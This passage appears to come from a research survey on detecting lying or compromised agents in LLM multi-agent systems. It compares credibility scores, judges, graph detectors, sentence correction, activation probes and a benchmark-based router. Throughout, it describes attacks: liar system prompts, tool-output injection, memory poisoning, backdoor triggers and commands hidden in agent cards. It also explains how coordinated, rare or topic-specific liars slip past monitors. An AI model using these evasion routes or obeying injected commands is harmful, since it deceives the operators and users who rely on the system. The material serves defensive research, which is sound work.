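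In one of the two sets of essays, the best predictor of the supportive agent's rating was how much the probabilities varied over its first three tokens. In the other, it was the median probability over the whole response. Correlations with the judge's ratings ran from 0.24 to 0.39 for the supportive agent and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the critic. Keramati and colleagues report the best of many features for each rating, so the correlations would probably be weaker on new essays.

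A second paper, *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), proposes a wider study that would compare token probabilities, a judge's ratings and correct answers on essays, mathematics and factual questions. Its results so far cover only the essays, and nearly all are averages of the earlier paper's results, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Despite the title, no agent in the experiment had a liar role.

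The mean correlation was much higher for the supportive agent (0.34) than for the critic (0.18). Token probabilities also identified serious failures, such as invented evidence, better in the supportive agent's arguments (AUROC 0.80) than in the critic's (0.63). The critic's tokens had lower probabilities through most of the response, so a system that scored agents by token probability could penalise a useful critic for its role.

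A token's probability also depends on everything in the prompt, including the liar role, so a model told to give a wrong answer may assign that answer a high probability. The essay experiments can't show whether this happens, since they compare the probabilities only with a judge's ratings of honest agents. A direct test would give the same questions to honest agents and liars, mark their answers and check whether the liars' probabilities were lower.

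### When the judge's role changes

A judge is usually a language model with its own system prompt, which someone could also replace. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on its role. They gave 16 small models a question, a reference answer and a solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Each configuration covered 64,824 judgments on eight benchmarks.

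The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, so even a capable judge with a reference answer in its prompt can misjudge about one solution in ten. Most judges in the previous experiments had less help.

Laddha and colleagues then gave several judges six new roles, such as a strict marker, a lenient marker, and one that marks mainly on logic. The table includes two limits on the length of the judge's response: 10 tokens, enough for a verdict, and 8,192 tokens, enough for long reasoning.

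| Judge | Response limit | New role | Accuracy, usual role → new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10 | Lenient | 89.5% → 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | Lenient | 86.8% → 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | Strict | 88.2% → 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8,192 | Strict | 87.6% → 75.7% |

The assigned role barely affected the strongest judges when they gave quick verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10 points in a role that involved forgiving errors and giving partial credit. Phi-4-mini lost 12 points as a strict marker, but only when it could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a role more chances to influence the verdict.

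These roles changed the judge's marking standard but did not include an instruction to lie. A lenient judge distorts scores less than a lying judge would. If a lenient judge accepted every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time would score 86%, and a liar that is always wrong would score 30%. The honest agent would still rank higher, though the gap would be 56 points instead of 80. If the judge reversed every verdict, the liar would score 100% and the honest agent 20%, and a credibility system would shift its weight to the liar.

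Adding judges barely improved accuracy. Among juries drawn from the five best judges, the most accurate had three members and scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 97% of the time, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Debate between judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement that Laddha and colleagues tried, because a judge that had been right could adopt another's confident wrong verdict. A panel might still outvote one judge assigned to lie, but these experiments don't test that.

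Wu and colleagues let attackers interfere with their system's scoring. Answer accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, to 84% and 85%. Their method combines many small comparisons, so a few false scores have limited influence. A credibility system that relies on one judge for every reward has less protection against false scores.

### Weak agents, specialists and rare lies

Even error-free grading measures how often an agent is right, not whether it is trying to be. An honest agent that guesses on yes/no questions scores 50%, and so does a capable agent that lies on a random half of them. Restoring the original prompt will help the lying agent but not the guessing agent, which needs a better model or an easier task.

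Specialists can also receive unfair scores. If one question in ten is about law, an agent that is right on 95% of legal questions and 50% of all others has an overall accuracy of 54.5%. When the other agents are right 70% of the time on every subject, the specialist will have the lowest weight, even on the legal questions where it is the best member of the group. Keeping a separate score for each subject would solve this, but each score would rest on fewer marked answers.

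An agent that rarely lies can score almost as well as an honest one. If an agent would normally be right 80% of the time but lies on one question in 20, its accuracy is 76%. An operator would need about 650 marked answers to catch 80% of such liars while wrongly flagging 5% of honest agents.

A lie may stop affecting the liar's credibility score long before that. Suppose the group answers the other questions correctly and all five agents share the credit equally. With a learning rate of 0.1, each right answer raises every score by 2%, up to a limit of 1. If the liar takes all the blame for one wrong answer, its score falls from 1 to 0.9 but returns to 1 after six right answers. Subtracting the average contribution, as Ebrahimi and colleagues seem to do in their numerical examples, would prevent this recovery, because an equal share of the credit would no longer raise anyone's score.

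SentinelNet can respond to a single lie because it scores each message as it arrives. But it must then detect a false message without using the agent's record, and on a question that most models get wrong, a 3-billion-parameter scorer may well make the same mistake.

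## Classifiers that look for liars in messages or inside the model

A scorer that makes the same mistakes as the agents can't mark their answers on a hard question, but it may not need to mark them to find a liar. An agent told to push a wrong answer may write differently from one trying to solve the problem, and a classifier can learn the difference from examples. Other classifiers look for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes while it writes. Both kinds can instead learn to detect something that accompanies lying in their training data, such as a style of arguing or the wording of a system prompt.

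### G-Safeguard's labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, check the whole group after each round of messages:

1. A small text-embedding model converts each agent's messages into a vector, and does the same for the messages on each edge.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's vector with those of the agents it reads.
3. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
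4. The system deletes the outgoing edges of every agent it flags, so nobody reads that agent in the next round.

In simplified notation, layer $l$ of the network computes

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}=\text{COMB}\Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(\mathbf{h}_j^{(l-1)},\mathbf{e}_{ij}):j\in\mathcal{N}_i\big\}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is agent $i$'s vector, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agents it reads, and $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ describes the messages between $i$ and $j$. The functions AGGR and COMB pool the neighbours' vectors and merge them with the agent's own. This could help the network tell an agent that introduces a claim from one that repeats what it has just read.

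The network learns from conversations among GPT-4o mini agents, each labeled honest or compromised. Wang and colleagues tested it on groups running on five models, with three kinds of attack. In the first, they changed an agent's system prompt. On MMLU and CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, the compromised agent was given a wrong answer, told the answer was correct, and instructed to persuade the others, so it was closer to a sincere advocate than to a liar. In the second, an agent passed on a malicious instruction from a tool's output. In the third, an agent had false text in its memory.

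Attack success rate here is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, so it also counts honest mistakes. The table gives the rate after three rounds, with and without G-Safeguard, averaged over four topologies.

| Agents' model | Prompt, CSQA | Prompt, MMLU | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% → 29% | 33% → 20% | 38% → 3% | 16% → 10% |
| GPT-4o | 38% → 24% | 24% → 11% | 10% → 3% | 19% → 11% |
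| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% → 36% | 44% → 18% | 69% → 55% | 45% → 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% → 29% | 44% → 21% | 20% → 27% | 44% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% → 30% | 42% → 8% | 52% → 38% | 36% → 14% |

Before reading any messages, the GPT-4o mini agents were wrong on 29% of the CSQA questions. G-Safeguard therefore stopped the wrong answer from spreading but didn't make the honest agents more accurate than they were alone. On GSM8K, where the compromised agent just contradicted everyone, there was little damage to prevent, and the error rate averaged about 10% without the defence and 7% with it.

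The detector carried over fairly well to models it hadn't seen in training. The clear exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which tool attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four topologies. Perhaps the detector cut off honest Haiku agents whose messages would have steered the others away from the malicious instruction. Publishing the number of honest agents it flagged would help to settle this.

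Group size seems to matter less. A detector trained on groups of eight cut the rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

### Detectors trained only on honest groups

Operators rarely have labelled examples of lying agents, and new attacks may differ from earlier ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on honest conversations alone. It represents each agent with three vectors: the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average of the whole group's messages.

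In place of real attackers, they make artificial ones by adding random noise to some agents' message vectors:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i=\mathbf{x}_i+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{x}_i\|\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i}{\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i\|}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ is a random direction and $\alpha$, set to 0.8, is the size of the disturbance relative to the original vector. Training pulls the honest agents' representations together and pushes the noisy ones away. In use, the system scores each agent's anomaly as the negative of its average similarity to the group. It then cuts off the three agents with the highest scores.

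A single vector for a whole message can obscure a phrase that reveals a liar. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, a bi-level detector that uses a vector for each message and one for each token. It averages the group's vectors to represent the theme of the discussion, then measures each agent's distance from that theme at both levels. It is trained to match agents to the theme of their own conversation rather than to the theme of a different one.

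The two distances can disagree about who looks odd. XG-Guard combines them as

$$s=\hat{s}^{\,\text{message}}+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\hat{s}^{\,\text{message}},\hat{s}^{\,\text{token}}\big)\,\hat{s}^{\,\text{token}},$$

where the hats mark standardised scores. If the token scores tend to rank the agents in the opposite order to the message scores, the covariance is negative and reverses them. This turned out to be essential. Against tool attacks in a tree topology, the complete detector had an AUROC of almost 1.00, compared with 0.91 without tokens and 0.48 with a simple average of the two scores.

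Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on groups of GPT-4o mini agents. AUROC here measures how well the suspicion scores separate attackers from honest agents, and the AUROC values are averages over four topologies.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Prompt, MMLU | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
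| Tool | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Memory, CSQA | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

G-Safeguard has the best scores in the table, but it was trained on labelled attacks, while BlindGuard and XG-Guard were trained without any of the attacks in the table. Miao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and testing it on memory attacks. Its average AUROC on CSQA fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while BlindGuard's was 0.76. A supervised detector is therefore the better choice only if the operator can guess what kind of liar to expect.

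#### Cutting edges helps even when the detector guesses

How well a method detected attacks was only loosely related to how much damage the attacks did in these tests. On CSQA, XG-Guard's AUROC for prompt attacks was 0.12 higher than BlindGuard's, but the share of wrong answers after three rounds was only about 2 percentage points lower (22.5% with XG-Guard, 24.3% with BlindGuard).

Miao and colleagues also tested DOMINANT, an older anomaly detector. In the chain, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, yet cutting off the agents it flagged lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 30%. BlindGuard, with an AUROC of 0.80, lowered it to 24%. Removing any three agents sometimes removes an attacker, and it also leaves fewer channels through which a wrong answer can spread. As with AgentPrune, the experiment lacks a control that cuts off the same number of agents at random.

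Poor detection does more harm when the agents are easy to persuade. With Qwen3-8B agents in random topologies, prompt attacks on CSQA succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard.

### An unusual agent can be right

BlindGuard and XG-Guard measure how much an agent differs from the group, and neither ever checks an answer. A small calculation shows the consequences. In a group of $N$ agents, let two messages have a similarity of 1 if they make the same argument and $c$ if they don't. If $m$ agents make one argument and the rest make another, the anomaly scores of the two camps differ by

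$$\frac{(N-2m)(1-c)}{N}.$$

The smaller camp always has the higher score. Whether it is right doesn't enter the formula. The table uses eight agents and $c=0.2$.

| Situation | Minority's score minus majority's |
|---|---|
| One liar | 0.6 |
| Three liars with three different arguments | 0.4 |
| Three liars with the same argument | 0.2 |
| Four liars with the same argument | 0 |
| One honest agent is right, seven make the same mistake | 0.6 |

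A lone liar and a lone honest agent with the right answer look equally suspicious. Wu and colleagues' influence scores had the same weakness. The actual detectors use richer representations than this, but Pan and colleagues state that theirs assumes most agents in the conversation are benign.

XG-Guard can highlight the tokens that raised an agent's score, which gives some idea of what it has learned. In a prompt attack, the highlighted words included "should be accepted as accurate". That phrase is insistent but not false, and an honest agent defending a correct answer against a confused majority could easily write it. The highlighting also sometimes falls on punctuation, so operators should interpret it cautiously.

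The tests also make the task easier by fixing the number of attackers. Every group that Miao and colleagues tested had exactly three, and BlindGuard flagged exactly three agents. SentinelNet had the same advantage. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold for the anomaly score, which doesn't assume a number of attackers. Memory attacks on CSQA then succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 8% when BlindGuard always flagged three agents. This is encouraging, although every group still contained attackers.

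BlindGuard still worked against attackers designed with its method in mind. Its average AUROC for prompt attacks on CSQA was 0.79 against both these attackers and ordinary ones. Miao and colleagues call the adapted attack simple, so a more determined adversary might do better.

### Liars that support each other

The table of anomaly scores also shows why coordination helps liars. Three liars who make different arguments stand out by 0.4, but if they make the same argument, each resembles two other agents and the gap falls to 0.2. Each message can then look ordinary next to the others, and their agreement seems to honest agents like independent confirmation.

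Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, compared two liars working separately with two that coordinated, in groups with three honest agents. They tested three models on 400 questions from each of the benchmarks MMLU, CSQA and LogiQA (which tests logical inference). Coordination lowered average accuracy from 35.7% to 30.3%. Accuracy fell most in GPT-5 Nano groups, from 29.5% to 17.9%, and by only about one percentage point in GPT-3.5 Turbo groups, because their accuracy was already so low.

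#### Correcting a sentence or removing an agent

The defence in the same paper, STAR, does check facts. A language model reads each message sentence by sentence, marks each sentence true or false, states its confidence and writes a correction for anything false. An agent's suspicion score is the total confidence attached to its false sentences:

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{m}\mathbb{I}(z_{i,m}=0)\,\rho_{i,m}$$

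Here $z_{i,m}$ is 0 if the checker marks sentence $m$ false, and $\rho_{i,m}$ is the checker's confidence. If the score exceeds a threshold, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's message and excludes the agent from the final vote.

Because the score is a sum, it depends on how much an agent writes. In one example, the checker correctly marked a liar's conclusion false with a confidence of 0.4. An honest agent with two true sentences wrongly marked false at 0.3 each would score 0.6 and look worse than the liar.

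Luo and colleagues tested STAR's two remedies separately and compared STAR with detectors that isolate whole agents. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| Defence | Independent liars | Coordinated liars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR, exclusion from the vote only | 47.4% | 42.5% |
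| STAR, corrections only | 64.8% | 62.7% |
| STAR, both | 70.0% | 69.6% |

Correcting messages helped far more than excluding agents from the vote. Exclusion comes too late to help agents the liars have already persuaded. A correction reaches agents during the discussion and keeps the true parts of the message.

G-Safeguard allows a fairer comparison between correction and removal, because it silences an agent during the discussion. STAR with corrections alone beat it by 8 points against independent liars and by 3 against coordinated ones. The two systems also choose their suspects differently, so these gaps don't measure the effect of correction alone. Running STAR's checker and then deleting the suspects' messages instead of correcting them would isolate that effect.

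STAR's advantage may also come partly from adding another problem-solver to the group. A checker that writes "the correct statement is" can reveal the answer, so a group with STAR should be compared with the checker answering alone. On LogiQA, where the error can be in the inference from one true sentence to another, G-Safeguard beat STAR 52% to 41% against coordinated liars when the agents ran on GPT-5 Nano.

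When the liars coordinated, BlindGuard's advantage over no defence fell from 20 points to 18, while G-Safeguard's rose from 21 to 29. One would expect this if agreeing with each other makes liars less unusual but no less like the labelled attackers that G-Safeguard learned from.

The graph detectors require much less computation. BlindGuard added about 0.03 minutes to a conversation that took 0.53, while STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens. STAR found more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but this figure is recall, which does not count false accusations.

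#### Who endorses whom

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, look for the coordination itself. An auditor labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning one or merely giving information. From these labels it draws a second graph and searches for clusters of agents that keep endorsing each other. One of its suspicion scores for a cluster $C$ is

$$S(C)=\alpha\,S_{\text{loyalty}}(C)+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{aggression}}(C),$$

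where loyalty is the density of support within the cluster and aggression is how strongly its members attack outsiders who disagree. Other scores look for several agents concentrating on one victim and for clusters that reject everyone else.

Honest agents also form clusters when they agree on the right answer and challenge a liar, so GroupGuard treats a cluster only as grounds for further testing. It gives the suspects multiple-choice questions chosen to separate malicious agents from honest ones, and permanently cuts the outgoing edges of those that fail. Tao and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 88%.

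They describe the method as needing no training, but they choose the questions by trying them on simulated agents whose identities are known. For each question $q$, they estimate

$$f(q)=\mathbb{E}[\text{score of malicious agents}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{score of honest agents}]$$

and search for questions with a high value. The simulated attackers do much the same job as G-Safeguard's labelled examples, so a new kind of liar might answer the questions like an honest agent.

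The added damage from coordination is less certain than the papers' headline figures suggest. In Tao and colleagues' GroupGuard tests, which used groups of five with two attackers, the most effective coordinated attack made the group choose a wrong answer 51% of the time, averaged over three models and five benchmarks. The more effective of two attacks by separate agents did so 37% of the time. But when Luo and colleagues ran GroupGuard's coordinated attacks in their own tests, the group chose the attackers' answer 64% of the time, compared with 61% for independent liars. GroupGuard's attacks by separate agents used different prompts from its coordinated attacks, so some of the original 14-point gap may reflect more persuasive instructions.

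### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe classifies an agent's activations instead of its text. Activations are the model's internal numbers, which Zheng and colleagues used to estimate agents' confidence. Probes are usually linear, with a score of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ are learned. Researchers train a probe on true and false statements, or on honest and deceptive answers, and hope that the direction of $\mathbf{w}$ represents the difference.

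Like that confidence estimate, a probe requires access to the model's weights, but it might distinguish an honest agent that is mistaken from one that is lying, which no marking scheme can do. The mistaken agent's model has the fact wrong, so its activations should resemble those for a true statement. The activations might look different when an agent states the opposite of what its model would normally answer.

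#### Fifteen roles that contradict the facts

When a model plays a role, such as a flat-earther, it's unclear what counts as true for it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, even if the answer suits the role.

The dataset contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 100 yes/no questions for each of 15 roles, once in the role and once as the assistant. The roles are real-world (such as a conspiracy theorist), fictional (such as a Party member from *1984*) or historical (such as a medieval physician). The prompts describe the role but contain no instruction to lie or to give particular answers. The roles are therefore milder than "You are a liar", but closer to one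 that an attacker might disguise as an ordinary expert.

von Klinski and colleagues then tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. Many failed to flag the false answers given in a role, especially in a stricter version of the test that removes an obvious shortcut.

#### Role prompt or falsehood?

In the basic data, every false answer follows a role prompt and every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant". A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting only the prompt. Training data for some earlier probes have the same flaw, because each example comes with an instruction to be honest or dishonest.

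As a control, von Klinski and colleagues insert the assistant's true answer and the role's false one after the same role prompt, as if the model had written each in the role. They call this the shared-persona prefill. The next table compares two idealised probes.

| Prompt | Answer | Probe that detects the role | Probe that detects falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | True | Not flagged | Not flagged |
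| Flat-earther | False | Flagged | Flagged |
| Flat-earther | True | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Assistant | False | Not flagged | Flagged |

The basic data contain only the first two rows, where the probes behave identically. The control compares the second and third rows, where only the probe that detects falsehood can separate the answers. The fourth row also matters for a multi-agent system because it represents an agent whose weights make it lie even though its system prompt is intact.

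A probe that detects only the role adds little, because an operator with that much access can usually check the prompt directly. The same is true of a G-Designer encoder that reads the attacked prompt. A probe has to react to the falsehood to be worth using.

#### What the earlier probes had learned

The shared prompt removes one shortcut but leaves others. A true answer from a flat-earther is improbable, contradicts the role's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to play the role. A probe might fail because it reacts to any of these, so von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each:

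- **Likelihood.** The model sees examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- **The role's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as "$7\times6=13$", but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer in square brackets. Asked for $7+6$, the true answer breaks the rule, "(13)", while the false one follows it, "[11]".

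Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Many had evidently learned to recognise likely or obedient answers, which are usually true in ordinary training data.

A two-number example shows how this happens. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true answer and $-1$ for a false one, and let $k$ be $+1$ if the answer follows instructions and $-1$ if it doesn't. Suppose the probe's score is $w_t t+w_k k$. If every true answer in the training data follows instructions and every false one doesn't, then $t=k$ and the score is $(w_t+w_k)t$. A probe with $w_t=0.3$ and $w_k=0.7$ then classifies every training answer correctly. In the compliance test, $k=-t$, so the score becomes $(0.3-0.7)t$ and the same probe is wrong every time. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all weights with the same sum produce the same scores on it.

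Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, so that obeying the instruction no longer predicted whether an answer was true. The new probe performed best overall on the role and confounder tests, and it passed all three confounder tests. Because the eight earlier probes were also linear, the comparison supports the team's view that the choice of training data matters greatly.

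The compliance result matters for liar roles because an agent that follows the prompt "You are a liar" is obeying when it gives a false answer. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth would rate that answer as honest, and might flag the agent on the rare occasions when it breaks its role and tells the truth.

#### One probe for every kind of liar

The new probe has worked on short answers to questions with well-established facts, so it is unclear how well it would work in a long debate, where agents read many claims that contradict what their models would normally say. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) showing that a model's internal representation of truth can change substantially during a conversation. A probe might therefore miss a lie late in a discussion. It might also give different results for an honest agent persuaded by a liar and one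 that got the fact wrong on its own.

Deceptive agents don't always state falsehoods. The saboteurs that delayed a group or changed its problem could do so in true sentences, which a truth probe isn't designed to flag. Some researchers train broader deception probes on other kinds of dishonest behaviour, but Kretschmar and colleagues (2026) found that these can fail to generalise. An operator would probably need to test a probe separately on liars, sincere advocates of a wrong answer and agents that obstruct the work without lying.

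## Choosing agents by tested behaviour instead of self-description

Detectors that read messages or activations examine agents that already have work to do. In many systems, a router first chooses an agent for each task, usually based on the description each agent's owner has written. A lying agent with an attractive description can therefore get work before anyone has seen its answers.

### How a description wins work

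One common format for these descriptions is the Agent Card of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 for agents run by different organisations. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how a card leads to a task:

1. The owner publishes a file with the agent's name, a description and a list of skills, in ordinary language.
2. A router, itself a language model, fetches the cards of possible agents and copies their text into its own prompt.
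3. The router picks the agent whose text seems to suit the task and sends the task there.

None of these steps tests whether the agent has the abilities listed on its card. A card can carry a cryptographic signature, but this proves only who published the card.

The wording of a description can strongly affect which option a model chooses, even if the options are otherwise the same. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two tools with identical interfaces and found that editing one tool's description could make models use that tool disproportionately often.

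Labels can affect which agents a model relies on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators, which assign work to other agents, with four subagents each, one of which had a risky goal. Labels showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and swapping these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. Of the three defences they tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

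Another defence is to screen the descriptions. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used language models as judges to check agents' cards for manipulation. On real cards with planted attacks, the best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On synthetic cards, nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks. But if a liar copies an honest tax specialist's card word for word, no check of the text alone can tell the two agents apart.

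### ANTAP's entrance test

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, take the description out of the decision altogether. Their router, ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker), gives each agent a test when it registers:

1. The agent answers a set of trusted benchmark questions with known answers.
2. The system records +1 if the answer is correct and the agent made no unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise.
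3. An embedding model converts each question into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. A regularised linear fit finds weights for each agent that predict its results from these vectors.
5. When a new question arrives, the router uses the weights to score every agent and picks the one with the highest score.

The weights are

$$W^*=Y(QQ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}Q,$$

where $Q$ has one row for each benchmark question and $Y$ has one row of results for each agent. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, keeps the weights small when there is little evidence. For a new question with vector $\mathbf{z}$, the agents' scores are $W^*\mathbf{z}$.

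Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for history and one for computer security. The benchmark has two history questions, each with the vector (1, 0), and two security questions, each with the vector (0, 1). Here, an agent's weight for a topic is its right answers on that topic minus its wrong ones, divided by the number of questions on that topic plus $\lambda$. The last column gives each agent's score on a new question that is more about security than history, with the vector (0.6, 0.8).

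| Agent | History results | Security results | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | (0, 0.67) | 0.53 |
| Liar | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | (−0.67, −0.67) | −0.93 |

The router picks the honest agent. The liar would score −0.93 even if it described itself as the world's leading security expert, because the calculation doesn't use its description.

### Results against false descriptions

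The main experiments used four honest agents and one malicious one, all running on open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The honest agents acted as archivist, mathematician, programmer and strategist. ANTAP learned its weights from 1,000 MMLU questions, and Alsheich and colleagues tested it on 1,500 other MMLU questions. They also used Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

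The experiments compared ANTAP with AutoGen's router, which reads agents' descriptions, and with EmbedLLM, which matches learned vectors for questions and agents. Attack success rate here is essentially the share of questions that the router sends to the malicious agent. For backdoored agents, which misbehave when a trigger appears in the question, the rate is calculated only over questions with the trigger.

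| Test | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| False description, MMLU: accuracy | 65.1% | 46.3% | 12.3% |
| False description, MMLU: attack success | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| False description, BBH: attack success | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Five backdoored agents, MMLU: attack success | 0.3–2.4% | 12.2–21.3% | 73.2–78.8% |

The paper's headline range for MMLU, 0.2% to 2.4%, combines both kinds of attack. For false descriptions alone, the figure is 0.2%.

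That 0.2% suggests that false descriptions have little effect on ANTAP, but it is weak evidence that ANTAP can recognise a capable liar. The malicious agent in the false-description test was a dummy that answered every question wrongly, so it scored −1 on every registration question. Almost any router that used the test results would avoid it.

AutoGen's 75.3% is also a special case. The malicious agent's description contained a command to the router as well as a false claim of skill, and the router ran on a model with only 3 billion parameters. A stronger model might ignore the command and still believe a plausible claim. The experiments don't separate the effect of the command from the effect of the claim.

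On questions without triggers, ANTAP's strongest honest agent answered correctly about 71% of the time, and ANTAP's best configuration scored 70.5% with no successful attacks. Sending every question to that agent would probably have been about as accurate and just as safe, so these tests provide little evidence that ANTAP gains much from matching questions to specialists.

### Agents that misbehave only on some topics

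An agent that behaves well on most topics is harder to exclude. Alsheich and colleagues made one by changing only an agent's system prompt, the closest of their tests to a replaced role. The agent answered normally, but on computer-security questions it also made an unauthorised tool call. A test that marked only the answers might have given it a good score, since they could still be correct. ANTAP's coding counted the tool call as a failure.

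In tests with different models, prompt lengths and numbers of agents (from 2 to 19), attacks succeeded against ANTAP between 0.5% and 4.6% of the time and against AutoGen between 19% and 35% of the time. Attacks on AutoGen had succeeded 75% of the time in the main test, even though the malicious agent's description contained a command in both cases, so the size of ANTAP's advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

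The backdoored agents had a fault in their weights but ordinary descriptions. Half of ANTAP's registration questions contained the trigger, so the router had already learned from the misbehaviour it later had to avoid.

Alsheich and colleagues then removed the triggered questions from registration. The attack success rate was still only 0.6% to 4.6%, and they conclude that ordinary questions are enough to protect the router. But the backdoored model was right on only about 33% of questions without the trigger, compared with 71% for the best honest agent, so its low accuracy alone could explain why the router avoided it. A fairer test would use a backdoored agent that is as accurate as the best honest one on ordinary questions.

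The two-topic example illustrates this possibility if we add a topic liar that gets both history questions right and both security questions wrong. The table gives the scores for the same new question, (0.6, 0.8), with and without security questions at registration.

| Agent | Both topics tested | Only history tested |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.53 | 0 |
| Topic liar | −0.13 | 0.40 |

If the benchmark covers only history, the router sends a security question to the agent that lies about security, because it uses that agent's good history results in place of the missing security results.

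A large benchmark doesn't solve this if the agent rarely misbehaves. If one question in 1,000 would provoke it, a random set of 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of including at least one such question. Even if the set includes one, a single −1 among 1,000 results would barely change the weights.

### When the question's wording changes

ANTAP still depends on the question's embedding, which an adversary can change by altering the question. Alsheich and colleagues tested this attack on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks that an agent should refuse. All the agents were honest, and an attack succeeded if the router chose an agent that complied.

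With unaltered requests, the rate was 54.6% for ANTAP and 64.2% for EmbedLLM. The paper's text gives 64.8% and 69.9%, but the later test uses the lower figures. With altered requests, ANTAP's rate stayed between 55% and 63%, while EmbedLLM's rose above 86%.

ANTAP was clearly more stable, but it sent more than half of the harmful requests to agents that complied even before anyone altered them. One reason may be that registration used only 32 requests.

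Innocent rewording of a question can also change which agent is chosen. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, studied routers that find the benchmark questions most similar to a new one and choose the agent that did best on them. With groups of artificial specialists, these routers did well on the original questions but fell to near-random accuracy on reworded ones. A router that read the agents' descriptions was much more consistent, but less accurate on some of the original questions.

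ANTAP may be steadier because it fits a linear function instead of copying the nearest results. Huot and colleagues also warn that their artificial specialists had sharper boundaries than real agents would. But a topic liar makes any instability more dangerous, because ANTAP avoids the liar only on questions whose embeddings resemble those the liar failed. If a security question in the example had the vector (0.92, 0.39) because it contained a lot of historical vocabulary, the topic liar would score 0.35 and the honest agent 0.26.

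### When an agent's role changes after registration

ANTAP's weights describe an agent as it was when it was tested. Suppose that a week later someone replaces the honest agent's system prompt with one that tells it to lie. Its weights are still (0, 0.67), its score on the new question is still 0.53, and the router keeps sending it security questions.

ANTAP can therefore guarantee that an agent won't get tasks by describing itself falsely, but it can't detect a trusted agent that has started to lie. It may increase the damage such an agent does, because the agent with the best test results gets the most tasks. The topologies trained on honest agents had a similar weakness when an attacker took over an agent with many outgoing edges.

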